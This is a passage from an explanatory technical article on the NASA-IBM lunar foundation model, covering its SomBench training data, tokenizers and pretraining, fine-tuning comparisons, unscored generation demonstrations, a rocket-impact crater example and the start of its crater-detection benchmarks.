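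Fraccaro and colleagues describe their training data as globally distributed, in contrast to an earlier lunar model trained on a handful of Apollo sites. This description fits the WAC tiles. The NAC tiles come only from selected sites, although they are more varied than the earlier model's tiles because the 432 terrain mosaics come from many places.

The team selected 11,302 NAC images, but most did not line up precisely with one another or with a terrain model. It kept only images that did, so 99.97% of the NAC tiles have elevations at 3 m per pixel. These tiles show only a few places, though under many lighting conditions, so a model trained on them might do worse on metre-scale terrain unlike any of those places.

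Polar data are scarcer still. Layers such as the map of permanent shadow exist for 6,871 WAC tiles (0.7% of the total) and 6,072 NAC tiles (0.6%). An even survey would give a similar share, because the two polar caps occupy just under 1% of the Moon's surface, but this is small for a model whose main uses include the search for polar ice. Some measurements could have been included in more tiles. The hydrogen map extends to 60° latitude and the laser brightness map to 50°, yet they appear in exactly as many WAC tiles as the shadow map, which suggests that the team attached them only within the caps.

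The layers vary in completeness. Every tile includes the elevation, gravity and global temperature maps. Across the WAC tiles, one of the radar maps is missing about 41% of its pixels, and roughly a quarter of the tiles lack Kaguya's mineral maps. Only 35% of NAC tiles have the rock map from Diviner, a gap that is harder to explain because 99% have another Diviner map covering the same latitudes. NASA lists the dataset as NASA Lunar FM Bench and describes the current release as the final version, so an update is unlikely to fill these gaps.

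### Lighting and position errors

Sunlight still affects how the surface looks in the photographs after the layers are aligned. A lunar day has about two weeks of light followed by two weeks of darkness, and the Moon has almost no air to soften shadows. IBM Research notes that the dust also looks different depending on the angle of the light.

Patil and colleagues warn that a model may learn the lighting instead of the geology. If most of the craters in its training images have a dark crescent along one wall, it may learn to detect the crescents. It would then miss craters photographed near noon, and might mark the shadow of a hill as a crater. The model could still score well overall if the test images had the same kind of lighting as the training images.

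SomBench offers some protection against models relying too much on lighting, because its repeated views show the same ground under different lighting. The ten NAC sites are especially useful because their images line up. Every tile also comes with the angles of the Sun and the camera, which a developer can give to the model as an input or use to choose a balanced set of training images. Developers can also use the angles to calculate the model's score separately for low, medium and high Sun. If the score falls sharply in one group, the model probably depends too much on lighting.

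The other main weakness is uncertainty in the images' positions. The Moon has very few surveyed points on the ground, mainly reflectors that scientists can locate precisely. Elsewhere, the accuracy of an image's position depends on how well its makers knew the spacecraft's orbit and where the camera was pointing. Mapmakers can reduce the error by matching images to one another and to a reference map, but offsets of tens of metres can remain.

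An error of tens of metres hardly matters in a WAC tile, because it is less than one pixel. At NAC scale, an error of 30 m is 30 pixels, enough to move a crater 20 m wide completely off its label. Fraccaro and colleagues had to shift some outlines of volcanic patches by hand because the NAC images beneath them were out of place.

The NAC tiles used for pretraining largely avoid the problem because the team limited them to images that match one another and their terrain models. Researchers who add other NAC images may encounter it. The camera team's download page, LROC's *Curated Downloads*, says the images in its NAC mosaic of the south pole "were not registered to one another". Errors are more likely on steep ground, particularly when the only elevation map available is much coarser than the photograph.

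Patil and colleagues recommend using images that have been matched to a reference map where they exist, and comparing several images of a feature where they do not. They also advise against giving coordinates with more decimal places than the data support. A model may outline a boulder to the nearest metre within its tile even though the tile is tens of metres from its true position on the Moon. That error would matter to a crew trying to land beside the boulder.

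## How the model works and how it was trained

In pretraining, the NASA-IBM LFM predicts the hidden parts of a tile as tokens, which are code numbers that each stand for a small patch of an image or a single measurement. *TerraMind* (Jakubik, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for satellite data of the Earth. Fraccaro and colleagues followed it closely, but for the Moon they also gave the model the lighting and viewing angles of each photograph and trained it on 1 m and 100 m tiles together.

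The team first trained nine tokenizers, which are networks that turn image patches into codes. It then ran the tokenizers over the dataset once and stored the codes to avoid recomputing them at every training step. Finally, it trained the main model on the stored codes and the original pixels.

### Turning images into codes

The model takes in squares of 256 by 256 pixels. The team cropped these from the corners of the 512-pixel tiles because crops at random positions would not have lined up with the stored codes. A WAC crop is 25.6 km wide and a NAC crop is 256 m wide. The elevation, slope and other image layers are resampled to the photograph's pixel grid.

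A tokenizer divides each layer into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A crop has 16 patches along each side, or 256 in all. Each patch covers a square of ground 1.6 km wide in a WAC crop and 16 m wide in a NAC crop.

A patch of a WAC photograph has five colour bands, so it contains 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 brightness values. The tokenizer reduces these to five numbers and rounds each one to a permitted level. The first three numbers have eight levels each, the fourth has six and the fifth has five. The number of possible combinations is

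8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 15,360

Each combination is one code in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Suppose the levels are numbered from zero and a patch comes out as 3, 0, 7, 2 and 4. One way to turn them into a single code number is

3 + (0 × 8) + (7 × 64) + (2 × 512) + (4 × 3,072) = 13,763

The tokenizer learns which patches should share a code by rebuilding the image from its codes. Its decoder, a second network, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the codes. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. An older method learns a list of codes during training instead of rounding. Jakubik and colleagues found that both methods reached the same quality on Earth images, but rounding was more stable and needed less tuning.

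Each of the nine tokenizers corresponds to one image layer. The five layers in WAC tiles are visible light, ultraviolet, elevation, slope and aspect. The four in NAC tiles are a black-and-white photograph and sharper elevation, slope and aspect layers.

Fraccaro and colleagues also used a small network pretrained on ImageNet to assess the visual features of the rebuilt images as well as their individual pixels. The main model started from random weights, but ImageNet's everyday photographs had a small, indirect influence on the lunar codes through this network.

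Compressing 1,280 values into one code loses detail, which the designers accept because they mainly want similar patches to get similar codes. In one of TerraMind's experiments, bridges disappeared from the rebuilt images of rivers. Rebuilt images had more false detail with a vocabulary of 32,000 codes than with one of 16,000. On the Moon, a crater 300 m across is three pixels wide in a WAC image, so it could easily be lost from the code for its patch. Fraccaro and colleagues do not report how accurately their tokenizers rebuild lunar images.

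The main model can still use such details because it also receives the original pixels. For a pixel input, a simple layer of weights converts the values in a patch into a list of 768 numbers. For a code, the model looks up a list of the same length. Both kinds of input can describe the same ground, but the model is trained to predict only codes.

### Predicting the hidden codes

Each image layer has 256 coded patches, so a WAC crop with five layers has 1,280 and a NAC crop with four has 1,024. Each crop also comes with single values, such as the height of the Sun or the average gravity, and each value becomes one token.

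At every training step, the program decides how many tokens of each modality to show the model and how many to ask it to predict. It starts by drawing a set of fractions that add up to one, using a Dirichlet distribution:

f(p₁, …, p_M) = (1 / B(α)) × p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_M^(α_M − 1)

Here M is the number of modalities available for the tile, and p₁ to p_M are their shares of the token budget. Small α values usually give most of the budget to one or two modalities, while larger values make the shares more equal. B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The program makes one draw for the tokens it shows the model and another for those it hides.

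Suppose the program may show 200 tokens and hide 200 others. In the first draw, elevation gets a share of 0.70, visible light 0.25, lighting and position 0.04, and slope 0.008. The remaining 0.002 is spread over the other modalities, which round down to no tokens at all. In the second draw, visible light gets 0.9 and ultraviolet 0.1. These budgets are invented, but the result would look like this:

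| Modality in a WAC crop | Tokens available | Shown | Hidden, to predict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible light | 256 | 50 | 180 |
| Ultraviolet | 256 | 0 | 20 |
| Elevation | 256 | 140 | 0 |
| Slope | 256 | 2 | 0 |
| Aspect | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting and position | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Averages of other maps | Up to 28 | 0 | 0 |

In this case the model has to predict most of a photograph from the shape of the ground, the position of the Sun and a few fragments of the photograph. At the next step it might have to predict elevations from a photograph. Some draws leave out whole modalities, which prepares the model for tasks where only one kind of data is available.

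The encoder turns the visible tokens and patches into lists of numbers and refines them through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every list using information from the others, so the numbers for a patch of shadow can depend on a nearby rim. A decoder, also with 12 layers, then assigns a probability to each of the 15,360 possible codes at every hidden image position.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is

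loss = −ln(probability given to the correct code)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the correct code a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the probability is 0.01. A model that gave all 15,360 codes equal probability would have a loss of ln(15,360), or about 9.64.

Some layers were much harder for TerraMind to predict than others. The base version's final loss was 2.19 on elevation, 5.67 on optical images and 7.84 on one type of radar image. A loss of 2.19 is equivalent to guessing among about nine equally likely codes, and 7.84 to guessing among about 2,500. Fraccaro and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for the Moon, so it is unclear which layers the lunar model learned well.

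The method had performed well on Earth data in tests that Jakubik and colleagues ran on their own model. In the PANGAEA tests, where the first Prithvi usually lost to a U-Net trained from scratch, TerraMind Base averaged 58.4 across nine datasets against the U-Net's 57.6. Combining data types also helped. Adding radar to optical images raised TerraMind's score from 50.9 to 55.8 on crops in South Sudan, but only from 40.2 to 40.5 on crops in France.

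TerraMind can also generate a missing layer and use it as an extra input, a technique its developers call "thinking in modalities". On a flood-mapping test, adding a generated land-cover map raised the overlap with the correct water outlines from 82.3% to 84.8%. The lunar model can also generate missing layers, but Fraccaro and colleagues do not report using them to improve results on the four test tasks.

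### Lighting and viewing angles as inputs

The first change made for the Moon involves the angles that affect how a surface looks in a photograph. The incidence angle is the angle between the sunlight and the vertical, so it is 0° when the Sun is overhead and 90° when it is on the horizon. The emission angle is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down, and the phase angle is the angle between the directions to the Sun and the camera.

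On flat ground, a shadow's length is the object's height times the tangent of the incidence angle. A ridge 100 m high casts a 58 m shadow at an incidence angle of 30°, less than one WAC pixel, and a 373 m shadow at 75°, nearly four pixels. A model that wasn't given the angle would have to infer it from the image to tell a low ridge under a low Sun from a higher ridge under a higher Sun.

The NASA-IBM LFM can receive the angle directly. Each photograph comes with eight values: the three angles, the compass direction of the sunlight, the latitude and longitude where the Sun is overhead, and the latitude and longitude of the tile's centre. The program assigns each value a token for the interval it falls in. For example, a longitude of 87.49° falls between 87.25° and 87.50°. That interval is about 7.6 km wide at the equator, so many neighbouring NAC tiles have the same longitude token.

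These tokens go through the same random selection as the others, so the model does not always receive them during pretraining. This may be useful because a researcher can adapt the model to images without supplying the angles. For the crater and volcanic tests, Fraccaro and colleagues describe only images as inputs. If images were the only inputs, any benefit from the angles on those tasks must come from the encoder's pretraining.

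Including the position could let the model associate many properties that vary by region, such as gravity and titanium, with coordinates without learning much about the terrain. Keeping whole map zones out of training makes these associations less useful on the test areas.

### Training on two scales together

The second change was to train one model on both WAC and NAC tiles. Each of the 16 processors independently selects a batch of only WAC or only NAC tiles and calculates how the weights should change to reduce the loss on that batch. The system then averages these changes, so a typical update reflects both kilometre-scale landscapes and craters a few metres across.

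The two kinds of tile have separate tokenizers and layers for reading in pixels, but they share the encoder. Sharing makes sense if a crater rim relates to light and slope in much the same way at both scales. But if the surfaces differ too much, improving the shared weights for one scale might make them worse for the other.

Fraccaro and colleagues wanted the model to learn how regional context and metre-scale detail constrain each other. However, no training example combines a WAC image with a NAC image, so the model never has to find a NAC scene within the wider WAC view of the same place, or predict one from the other. It can connect the two scales only indirectly, through the shared weights and the single values attached to both kinds of tile.

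### Why 30 layers do not mean 30 images

Both technical papers describe SomBench as having more than 30 layers, but the model receives only nine of them as images, and at most five for any one tile. It receives about twenty others as averages. For each of these, the program averages the map over the whole tile, assigns the result to an interval and converts it into a single token. Because some sources have several bands, a tile can have up to 28 such averages, covering properties such as reflectance, temperature, minerals, hydrogen, gravity and roughness.

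Averaging loses little detail at NAC scale, where coarse maps such as gravity have only one value per tile. It loses much more at WAC scale, where a map with 240 m pixels has 213 × 213 = 45,369 values per tile but the model receives only their average. A very cold crater floor 5 km across would occupy less than 1% of a WAC tile and barely affect its average temperature.

No tile has all 28 values. About a dozen, including hydrogen and the depth at which ice could survive, exist only in the polar tiles, which make up less than 1% of the dataset. Coverage of others, such as titanium and rock abundance, ends well short of the poles. The model therefore had little data from which to learn about the measurements most relevant to ice, and it did not receive them as maps during pretraining.

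Fraccaro and colleagues are inconsistent about which layers they used. Their overview of the dataset marks radar and the map of permanent shadow as averaged inputs, but their detailed list of averaged values omits both, along with the geological map and Kaguya's 60 m mineral maps. They leave using all the layers to future work, so they probably pretrained the model without some of them.

A developer can still add new image layers during fine-tuning. The ice test adds six of its eight inputs this way, because only slope and aspect were image layers in pretraining. The encoder has to learn to use the six new layers from the labelled examples alone.

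### The training run

The encoder has the standard ViT-B design, a medium-sized transformer. Fraccaro and colleagues trained it together with the decoder for 150,000 steps, using 1,536 tiles at each step. The final run took about 1,100 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by a single graphics processor. With 16 processors, the elapsed time was

1,100 ÷ 16 ≈ 69 hours

or just under three days. Each step took about 1.65 seconds on average.

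The number of passes over the data follows from the size of the training set. The training shares that Patil and colleagues report for the two kinds of tile add up to about 1.51 million tiles. The run drew

150,000 × 1,536 = 230.4 million samples

so it used each tile about 153 times on average. Each sample is a crop from one corner of a tile, covering a quarter of its area. If the program chose the four corners equally often, the model saw each quarter about 38 times. It had a different selection of tokens each time, so the repetitions were not identical exercises.

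TerraMind's base version offers a comparison:

| | NASA-IBM LFM | TerraMind Base |
|---|---:|---:|
| Samples in the dataset | About 1.51 million for training | About 9 million |
| Processors | 16 NVIDIA H100 | 32 NVIDIA A100 |
| Length of final run | Just under 3 days | 12 days |
| GPU-hours | About 1,100 | 9,216 |

The H100 is a newer and faster processor, so the difference in computation is smaller than the difference in hours. TerraMind's paper gives the training time as six days in one place, but its total of 9,216 GPU-hours matches twelve days.

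The lunar figure excludes the computing used to train the nine tokenizers, encode the dataset and carry out any trial runs. Each tokenizer was trained on 4 to 20 processors, with 30 to 100 passes over its data. TerraMind's trial and final runs together took about 30,000 GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as the final run alone. Even so, a university group with access to a modest cluster could probably repeat the main lunar run.

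### Adapting the trained model

Fraccaro and colleagues tested full fine-tuning, a frozen encoder and LoRA. For a single layer, LoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning does.

Consider a layer that converts one list of 768 numbers into another. Its weights form a matrix W with

768 × 768 = 589,824 weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA instead learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then uses

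W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

where r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the layer can change. This α is a scaling factor, unrelated to the α values in the Dirichlet formula. The lunar team used a rank of 16 and an α of 32, so it multiplied the correction by two. The number of weights to train is

(768 × 16) + (16 × 768) = 24,576

or about 4% of the original layer. The approach works if the changes needed for a new task are simple enough to fit within those 16 directions. Having fewer weights to train can also help when labels are scarce, because the model has less freedom to memorize them.

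The team added the LoRA matrices to both main parts of each encoder layer. In a standard ViT-B, they would amount to about 3% of the encoder's size. IBM Research says LoRA left 90% of the base model's weights frozen, but LoRA freezes all the original encoder weights. IBM may have also counted the output layers, which are trained normally and can be large for crater detection.

The encoder can also work with smaller patches than it was trained on, without further pretraining. Using a technique called FlexiViT, the team resized the weights that read in each patch, much as an image is resized. For a one-band picture, a grid of 16 × 16 weights becomes 8 × 8. A patch of a WAC image is then 800 m wide instead of 1.6 km.

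The 8-pixel patches should help with small objects. In the coarser crater task, the typical labelled crater is about 16.5 pixels across, so it would fill roughly one of the original 16-pixel patches but spans about two of the smaller ones in each direction. The smaller patches also require more computation, because a 256-pixel image now has 1,024 patches instead of 256, and attention is computed over 16 times as many pairs of patches.

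Fraccaro and colleagues report the lunar model's test scores only with 8-pixel patches, not 16-pixel ones, so the benefit of resizing the patches is unknown. Resizing also complicates the comparison with ViT-B MAE, a transformer of similar size that learned to fill in hidden parts of everyday photographs. The public version of ViT-B MAE uses 16-pixel patches, and the researchers do not say in their paper whether they resized them.

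### How the team compared it with other models

Within each of the four test tasks, every encoder gets the same data split, loss and scoring method, and the same random rotations and flips of the training images. The output layers are also the same, except for two specialised models in the volcanic test that have their own.

The team ran the tests with TerraTorch, an open toolkit for adapting geospatial models. According to *TerraTorch* (2025), it lets researchers swap encoders by editing a configuration file. This makes it easier to keep the rest of an experiment constant.

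Six of the comparison models were pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXtV2-B are convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B MAE, SwinV2-B and DaViT-B are transformers. ResNet-50 is an older, smaller standard model. The other five are stronger and roughly the same size as the lunar encoder. Besides the random-initialization control, the team trained a ResNet-50 from random weights.

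The spread across the five seeds reflects only chance differences in fine-tuning. Fraccaro and colleagues report one final pretraining run, and another run might produce a somewhat better or worse encoder. Every seed also uses the same test examples. The volcanic task has only ten test images, so a different set could change its scores by more than the spread across seeds.

The protocol differs most between models in the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each training step. The team used lower rates in the earlier encoder layers of its pretrained model, to protect what those layers had already learned, but used one rate throughout each ImageNet model.

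| Task | Pretrained NASA-IBM LFM | ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|
| Craters | 0.00005, reduced by 35% for each earlier layer | 0.0001 throughout |
| Volcanic patches | 0.0001 in the encoder and 0.0003 in the output layers, reduced by 15% for each earlier encoder layer | 0.0001 throughout |
| Polar ice | 0.0003, reduced by 15% for each earlier encoder layer | 0.0003 throughout |

On the crater tasks, the reduction leaves the lunar model's first encoder layer with less than 1% of the learning rate used at the top. The first layer of each ImageNet model gets the full rate, so it is more likely to lose useful features during fine-tuning. Fraccaro and colleagues justify their choice by saying that the ImageNet models used settings common for their designs.

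That explanation is weakest for ViT-B MAE. The paper describes the gradual reduction as standard for transformers pretrained the way ViT-B MAE was, yet the team used it only for the lunar model. Better settings might also raise the scores of the other ImageNet models, but only tests would show by how much. TerraTorch includes a tool that searches for good settings automatically, which would make such tests easier.

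The learning rates also affect the random-initialization control. On the crater tasks, the randomly initialized copy used the same flat rate as the ImageNet models, so those results compare the architectures fairly evenly. A large gap between the random and pretrained copies is still good evidence that pretraining helped, but the exact size of the benefit is less certain.

### The experiments that are missing

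Even a comparison with a perfectly matched random copy would not show which parts of pretraining were useful. That would require ablations, which remove one component at a time, and the team has not yet run them for its two lunar changes. The lighting angles may have made little difference, or separate models for WAC and NAC might have worked better than one.

Three more pretraining runs would do much to answer this: one without the lighting and viewing angles, one with only WAC tiles and one with only NAC tiles. They could reuse the tokenizers and stored codes. If each run were as long as the original, the three would take about 3,300 GPU-hours in total, or less than nine days on the same 16 processors.

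A smaller experiment would test whether the pretraining data had to come from the Moon. The comparison with the random copy shows how much pretraining helps, but pretraining on other images might help nearly as much. TerraMind Base has the same basic encoder and its weights are public, so researchers could fine-tune it on the lunar tasks without another long pretraining run. They would have to adapt its input layers to lunar images. A score close to the NASA-IBM LFM's would mean that most of the benefit comes from the general method, while a much lower score would be stronger evidence for training on lunar data.

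## What the unscored demonstrations show

Before testing the NASA-IBM LFM on labelled tasks, Fraccaro and colleagues used it to generate missing layers of lunar tiles and compared the results with the real layers, mostly by eye. IBM published another demonstration, in which the model marks a crater made by a SpaceX rocket in August 2026. None of these examples comes with a score, so they can show that the model can do something, but not how often it succeeds.

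### Generating missing layers

The easiest task was to produce slope and aspect from elevation, because both follow from the heights by a fixed formula. If the ground rises by p metres for every metre travelled east, and by q metres for every metre travelled north, then

slope = arctan √(p² + q²)

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the slope is about 27° and the ground faces south-west. The team gave the model one elevation map at WAC scale and one at NAC scale, and both times the generated maps closely followed the real ones, including the crater rims and the directions of the ridges. Ordinary mapping software calculates slope and direction exactly, so the result is useful only as a check on pretraining, where a failure would have suggested a problem.

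In a harder test, the team gave the model an elevation map and lighting and position values, and it generated a WAC photograph. They ran the test twice for the same place, once with the Sun fairly low and once with it much closer to the horizon. The first image looked much like the real photograph, and most pixel differences were near zero. The second did not match pixel by pixel, but its shadows fell in the right direction for the Sun's position and its brightness changed across the scene as expected.

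A very low Sun makes the task harder because small errors in the terrain greatly change its brightness. The brightness of a matte surface is roughly proportional to the cosine of the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the ground. Tilting the ground 1° towards the Sun makes it about 3% brighter when that angle is 60°, but about 20% brighter when it is 85°. Lunar soil does not reflect light quite like a matte surface, but its brightness is similarly sensitive to slope when the Sun is low.

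Fraccaro and colleagues caution that this is a single example. They did not compare the result with conventional software, which can calculate shading and shadows from an elevation map. A larger test on SomBench's repeated views could measure how well the generated shadows overlap the real ones.

In the hardest task, the model started from one WAC photograph and generated everything else: the ultraviolet image, elevation, slope, aspect, lighting and position values, and the averages of other maps. It generated one layer at a time, adding each result to the input for the next. This helps the layers agree, but it also passes on mistakes. If the generated elevation map contains a false ridge, the slope map will probably contain it too, so agreement between generated layers is weak evidence that they are correct.

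In one example, the patterns in all four generated image layers resembled the real ones, and several of the averages were close. In another, the craters and ridges were in the right places but the whole elevation map was too high or too low, an error the team often saw. The averages for gravity, roughness and the soil temperature anomaly were near their real values, while others were further off. The close averages are hard to judge without a baseline, because a program that always gave the Moon's typical value might also be close on many tiles.

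The latitudes and longitudes the model generated were often wrong by tens of degrees. At the equator, a 20° error in longitude is about 600 km, more than 20 times the width of the input image.

### Why height and position go wrong

Adding 2,000 m to every height in an elevation map doesn't change the slopes, shading or shadows, so a photograph contains very little information about absolute height. There are some indirect clues, such as dark lava plains tending to be lower than bright highlands, but they give only a rough estimate.

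Longitude has a similar problem. The Sun is always almost directly above some point near the Moon's equator, so the incidence angle on level ground is given approximately by

cos(incidence angle) = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude − Sun's longitude)

The Sun's longitude here means the longitude of the point directly beneath it. The Sun's longitude and a crater's affect how the crater looks only through the difference between them. A crater at 20° east with the Sun above 70° east would look the same as an identical crater at 50° east with the Sun above 100° east. The model could tell them apart only by recognising the particular piece of ground, which it could not have learned to do in the zones that the team kept out of training.

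Latitude should be somewhat easier, because the length and direction of shadows together give a clue to it. Fraccaro and colleagues do not report errors in latitude and longitude separately, so it is unclear whether the model uses this clue. They attribute the failures to the model having learned local structure from pixels, with no direct way to relate it to a coordinate system for the whole Moon.

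The training method may contribute, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the correct token. Choosing the neighbouring interval of longitude is therefore penalized as heavily as choosing one on the far side of the Moon.

Some of the height error could also come from the elevation tokenizer, which represents each patch with a single code. Researchers could check this by encoding and decoding a real elevation map without using the main model. If the decoded map had the wrong height, at least part of the error would come from the tokenizer.

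For these reasons, Fraccaro and colleagues say that the generated layers are not scientific-grade and that the model cannot replace physical instruments. They present the examples as informal checks on pretraining and leave a systematic evaluation of generation outside the paper's scope.

The errors matter less for mapping craters or volcanic patches, because each tile already has coordinates and software can work out a crater's position from its place in the tile. They would matter more for a lander trying to find its position from a photograph. Fraccaro and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could teach the model absolute position, but they have not tested this.

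The problem of absolute height has a more established solution. Several methods for estimating terrain from a single photograph also use a coarse elevation map, which sets the overall height while the photograph supplies the detail. Another option is to use many photographs. *Improving Lunar Topography with Deep Learning Schrödinger Bridges* (Repasky, Mazarico and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a large area of terrain from 1,500 computer-rendered images, with gaps like those in NAC data. Barker, from the NASA-IBM team, is a co-author.

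### An earlier model with measured errors

Generated terrain can be assessed by measuring errors as well as by looking at sample images, as was done for an earlier lunar model trained on NAC images of a few Apollo sites. That model has about 30 million weights and works with four layers: photographs, elevation, surface direction and albedo (how reflective the ground is). Like the NASA-IBM LFM, it can generate any of its layers from the others.

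The developers compared generated layers with the real ones using RMSE, which measures the typical size of the error, and structural similarity, which measures how well local patterns match (1 is a perfect match). The table gives the results when the model received three layers and generated the fourth.

| Generated layer | Structural similarity | Reported RMSE | Reported range of the data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
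| Photograph | 0.726 | 0.301 | 0.098 |
| Elevation | 0.956 | 61.5 m | 355.6 m |
| Surface direction | 0.917 | 5.90 | 2.0 |
| Albedo | 0.932 | 7.75 | 0.080 |

The elevation maps had the right pattern but a typical error of about 17% of the range of heights. The developers calculated the similarity score after shading both maps with artificial light, so the score would not reveal a constant height error. They had also subtracted the average height from each elevation map before training, so the model did not have to learn absolute height.

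Having a map of surface direction as input also helped the model score high on elevation. Surface direction is calculated from the slope of the terrain, so the map nearly determines the elevations apart from a constant. When the model had only a photograph, structural similarity for elevation fell to 0.769. The developers cite scores of 0.608 and 0.93 for two other methods, but these are only loosely comparable because at least one was developed for Mars.

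The other three errors in the table are larger than the range of the data. Errors that large make little sense alongside such high similarity scores, so the errors and ranges are probably in different units. Only the elevation error can be interpreted with confidence.

The albedo results show the risk of judging generated maps by eye. Albedo, the reflectivity of the ground, depends mostly on composition and age rather than shape. Yet the model generated albedo from elevation alone with a structural similarity of 0.962, even though the values were poor. The developers suspect that it relied on statistical associations. Some of the NASA-IBM LFM's convincing patterns could have the same cause, which a few sample images would not reveal.

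### The proposal to sharpen temperature maps

IBM Research suggests that a lunar model could turn NASA's coarse temperature data into a more detailed heat map. Astronauts could use such a map to look for ice or choose a safer place for a base. Scientists can already add detail with physical simulations, but these are slow and expensive. A model could quickly pick out promising sites for researchers to simulate in full.

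This remains a proposal. IBM Research reports no test of it, and it is not among the four tasks on which Fraccaro and colleagues scored the model. The released model would also need further training, because in pretraining it received temperature only as averages over whole tiles and never learned to produce a temperature map.

The idea is plausible because sunlight, slope and shadow largely control ground temperature, and SomBench has much sharper maps of terrain than of surface temperature. A coarse temperature map would also help with the kind of error seen in the generated elevations, because software could set the overall level of the detailed temperatures by requiring them to agree with the coarse measurement.

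However, a model could match the coarse map and still put a very cold spot in the wrong place, or show one that doesn't exist, because a crater floor 1 km wide fills only about 0.35% of a 15 km pixel. Either error would be a serious problem in a search for ice.

Researchers could test the idea on the polar map of maximum temperature, which has 240 m pixels. They would blur the map to 15 km pixels, use the AI model to turn each coarse pixel back into about 3,900 fine ones, and compare the result with the original. The polar map comes from a heat model calibrated to Diviner measurements, so the test would show how well the AI model reproduces the heat model's results. Checking against real temperatures would require high-resolution measurements that were not used to train the AI model.

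### The crater left by a SpaceX rocket

An image in IBM Research's article highlights a new crater in red and documented craters in blue. Engadget reported that IBM gave the model an image of the impact and that it correctly identified the new crater on its first attempt, even though the crater closely overlaps an older one.

The upper stage of a Falcon 9 rocket, left over from the launch of Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost 1 lander in January 2025, made the crater. According to *NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter Images Falcon 9 Crater on Moon* (Gough, 2026), the stage weighed about 4,000 kg and struck the Moon at almost 9,000 km per hour. It hit on 5 August 2026 near Einstein crater, at the edge of the side that faces Earth.

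People found the crater without the model. According to NASA, independent astronomers first worked out that the stage was on course for the Moon. The agency's Center for Near Earth Object Studies then refined the prediction to an ellipse about 3.3 km long and 640 m wide. A few hours after the impact, the team operating Danuri, a South Korean lunar orbiter, photographed the predicted site. The team compared the photograph with earlier ones and found the new crater about 1 km from the predicted point.

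Danuri's team passed the coordinates to the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's camera team, which took its first pictures of the site on 11 August. LROC's *Falcon 9 Impact!* estimated that the crater was 18 m wide and less than 3 m deep, based on the length of its shadow. The account appeared on 18 August, more than three weeks before IBM published its image.

The crater is 18 m wide, less than a fifth the width of a WAC pixel, so IBM must have given the model a sharper photograph, probably one from the NAC. The orbiter's team had aimed that camera using Danuri's coordinates. If IBM used one of those photographs, people had found the crater before the model received the image.

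It is less clear how the model identified the crater as new. The crater detector that Fraccaro and colleagues describe works on a single image, and neither the image nor the lighting values give the date. Someone would need to compare the detector's boxes with an earlier photograph or a list of known craters. The Robbins catalogue would not help, because it was made for much larger craters. IBM does not explain where it got the documented craters shown in its image, or whether the model or a person made the comparison.

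Unlike many tests, this demonstration used a crater that the model could not have memorized from earlier photographs of the Moon, because the crater formed after they were taken. The result is reasonable evidence that the model can pick out a fresh crater about 18 pixels wide, even with another crater beside it.

The conditions may have been fairly easy, though. Four of the orbiter's images had incidence angles of 67° to 71°, well within the range of about 50° to 80° in the hand-labelled NAC images used for crater training and testing. The labelled images also come from sites that include an Apollo rocket-stage impact and a crater formed on 17 March 2013. Depending on which sites IBM used for fine-tuning, the detector may already have learned from similar examples.

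One success is also weak evidence of reliability. A detector that found only one in five new craters would have a 20% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. IBM did not report how many older craters the model missed in the image, how many false detections it made, or whether SwinV2-B found the new crater too.

A simple next test would be to run the same detector on six of the orbiter's other photographs of the crater, which would show whether its success depended on a favourable view. LROC published five with nearly the same sunlight but phase angles from 37° to 105°. High phase angles bring out rough ground, while low ones bring out differences in material. The sixth was taken at a steep angle across the crater, with most of the shadows hidden behind the terrain. Testing whether the detector can discover craters would need many pairs of earlier and later photographs, including pairs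 in which nothing had changed, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as new craters.

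## Crater detection tested against hand-made labels

SomBench's two crater tests score a model on thousands of hand-marked craters, so they give a much better idea of its reliability than a single rocket crater can. The NASA-IBM LFM beats every ImageNet model on the WAC images (about 100 m per pixel) but only ties with the best of them on the NAC images (about 1 m per pixel).

### The purpose of crater maps and the Robbins catalogue

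Geologists need to know the sizes of craters as well as their number. As LROC's *Every Crater on the Moon (Larger than 5 km)* explains, lava can bury every crater below a certain size and leave the larger ones visible. A shortage of small craters is therefore a sign that lava flooded the area. A detector that missed small craters would produce the same shortage on a map, so scientists who use its output to date terrain have to know how many craters it misses at each size.

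For mission planners, missing a crater matters more than a small error in a crater's diameter. A crater a few metres across can endanger a lander but is invisible at 100 m per pixel.

The labels for the coarser test come from the Robbins catalogue, compiled by the planetary scientist Stuart Robbins. According to *Moon Crater Database v1 Robbins* (Robbins, 2018), he searched WAC images, Kaguya images and shaded elevation maps several times each. He traced the visible rim of each crater by hand, placing a point about every 2.5 pixels, then fitted a circle and an ellipse to the points.

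Robbins (2019), in *A New Global Database of Lunar Impact Craters >1–2 km*, could only estimate the size down to which his catalogue is complete, 1 to 2 km, because he had no independent catalogue of smaller craters to check it against. He based the estimate on the distribution of crater sizes and on a few areas where he had tried to mark every crater larger than about 100 m. The catalogue is complete to smaller sizes on the lava plains, where the ground is flatter and craters are easier to identify.

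Patil and colleagues report a total of 2,033,574 craters, of which 1,296,879 are at least 1 km across and 6,972 are at least 20 km. The public download has about 1.3 million, so it probably leaves out craters smaller than 1 km.

### How the tests score a detection

A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score. The scoring program compares each box with the labelled ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

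The median labelled crater in the coarser test is 17 pixels across, or 1.7 km. Suppose the model draws a box of exactly the right size but 2 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15 × 17 = 255 pixels and together cover 289 + 289 − 255 = 323, so

IoU = 255 ÷ 323 = 0.79

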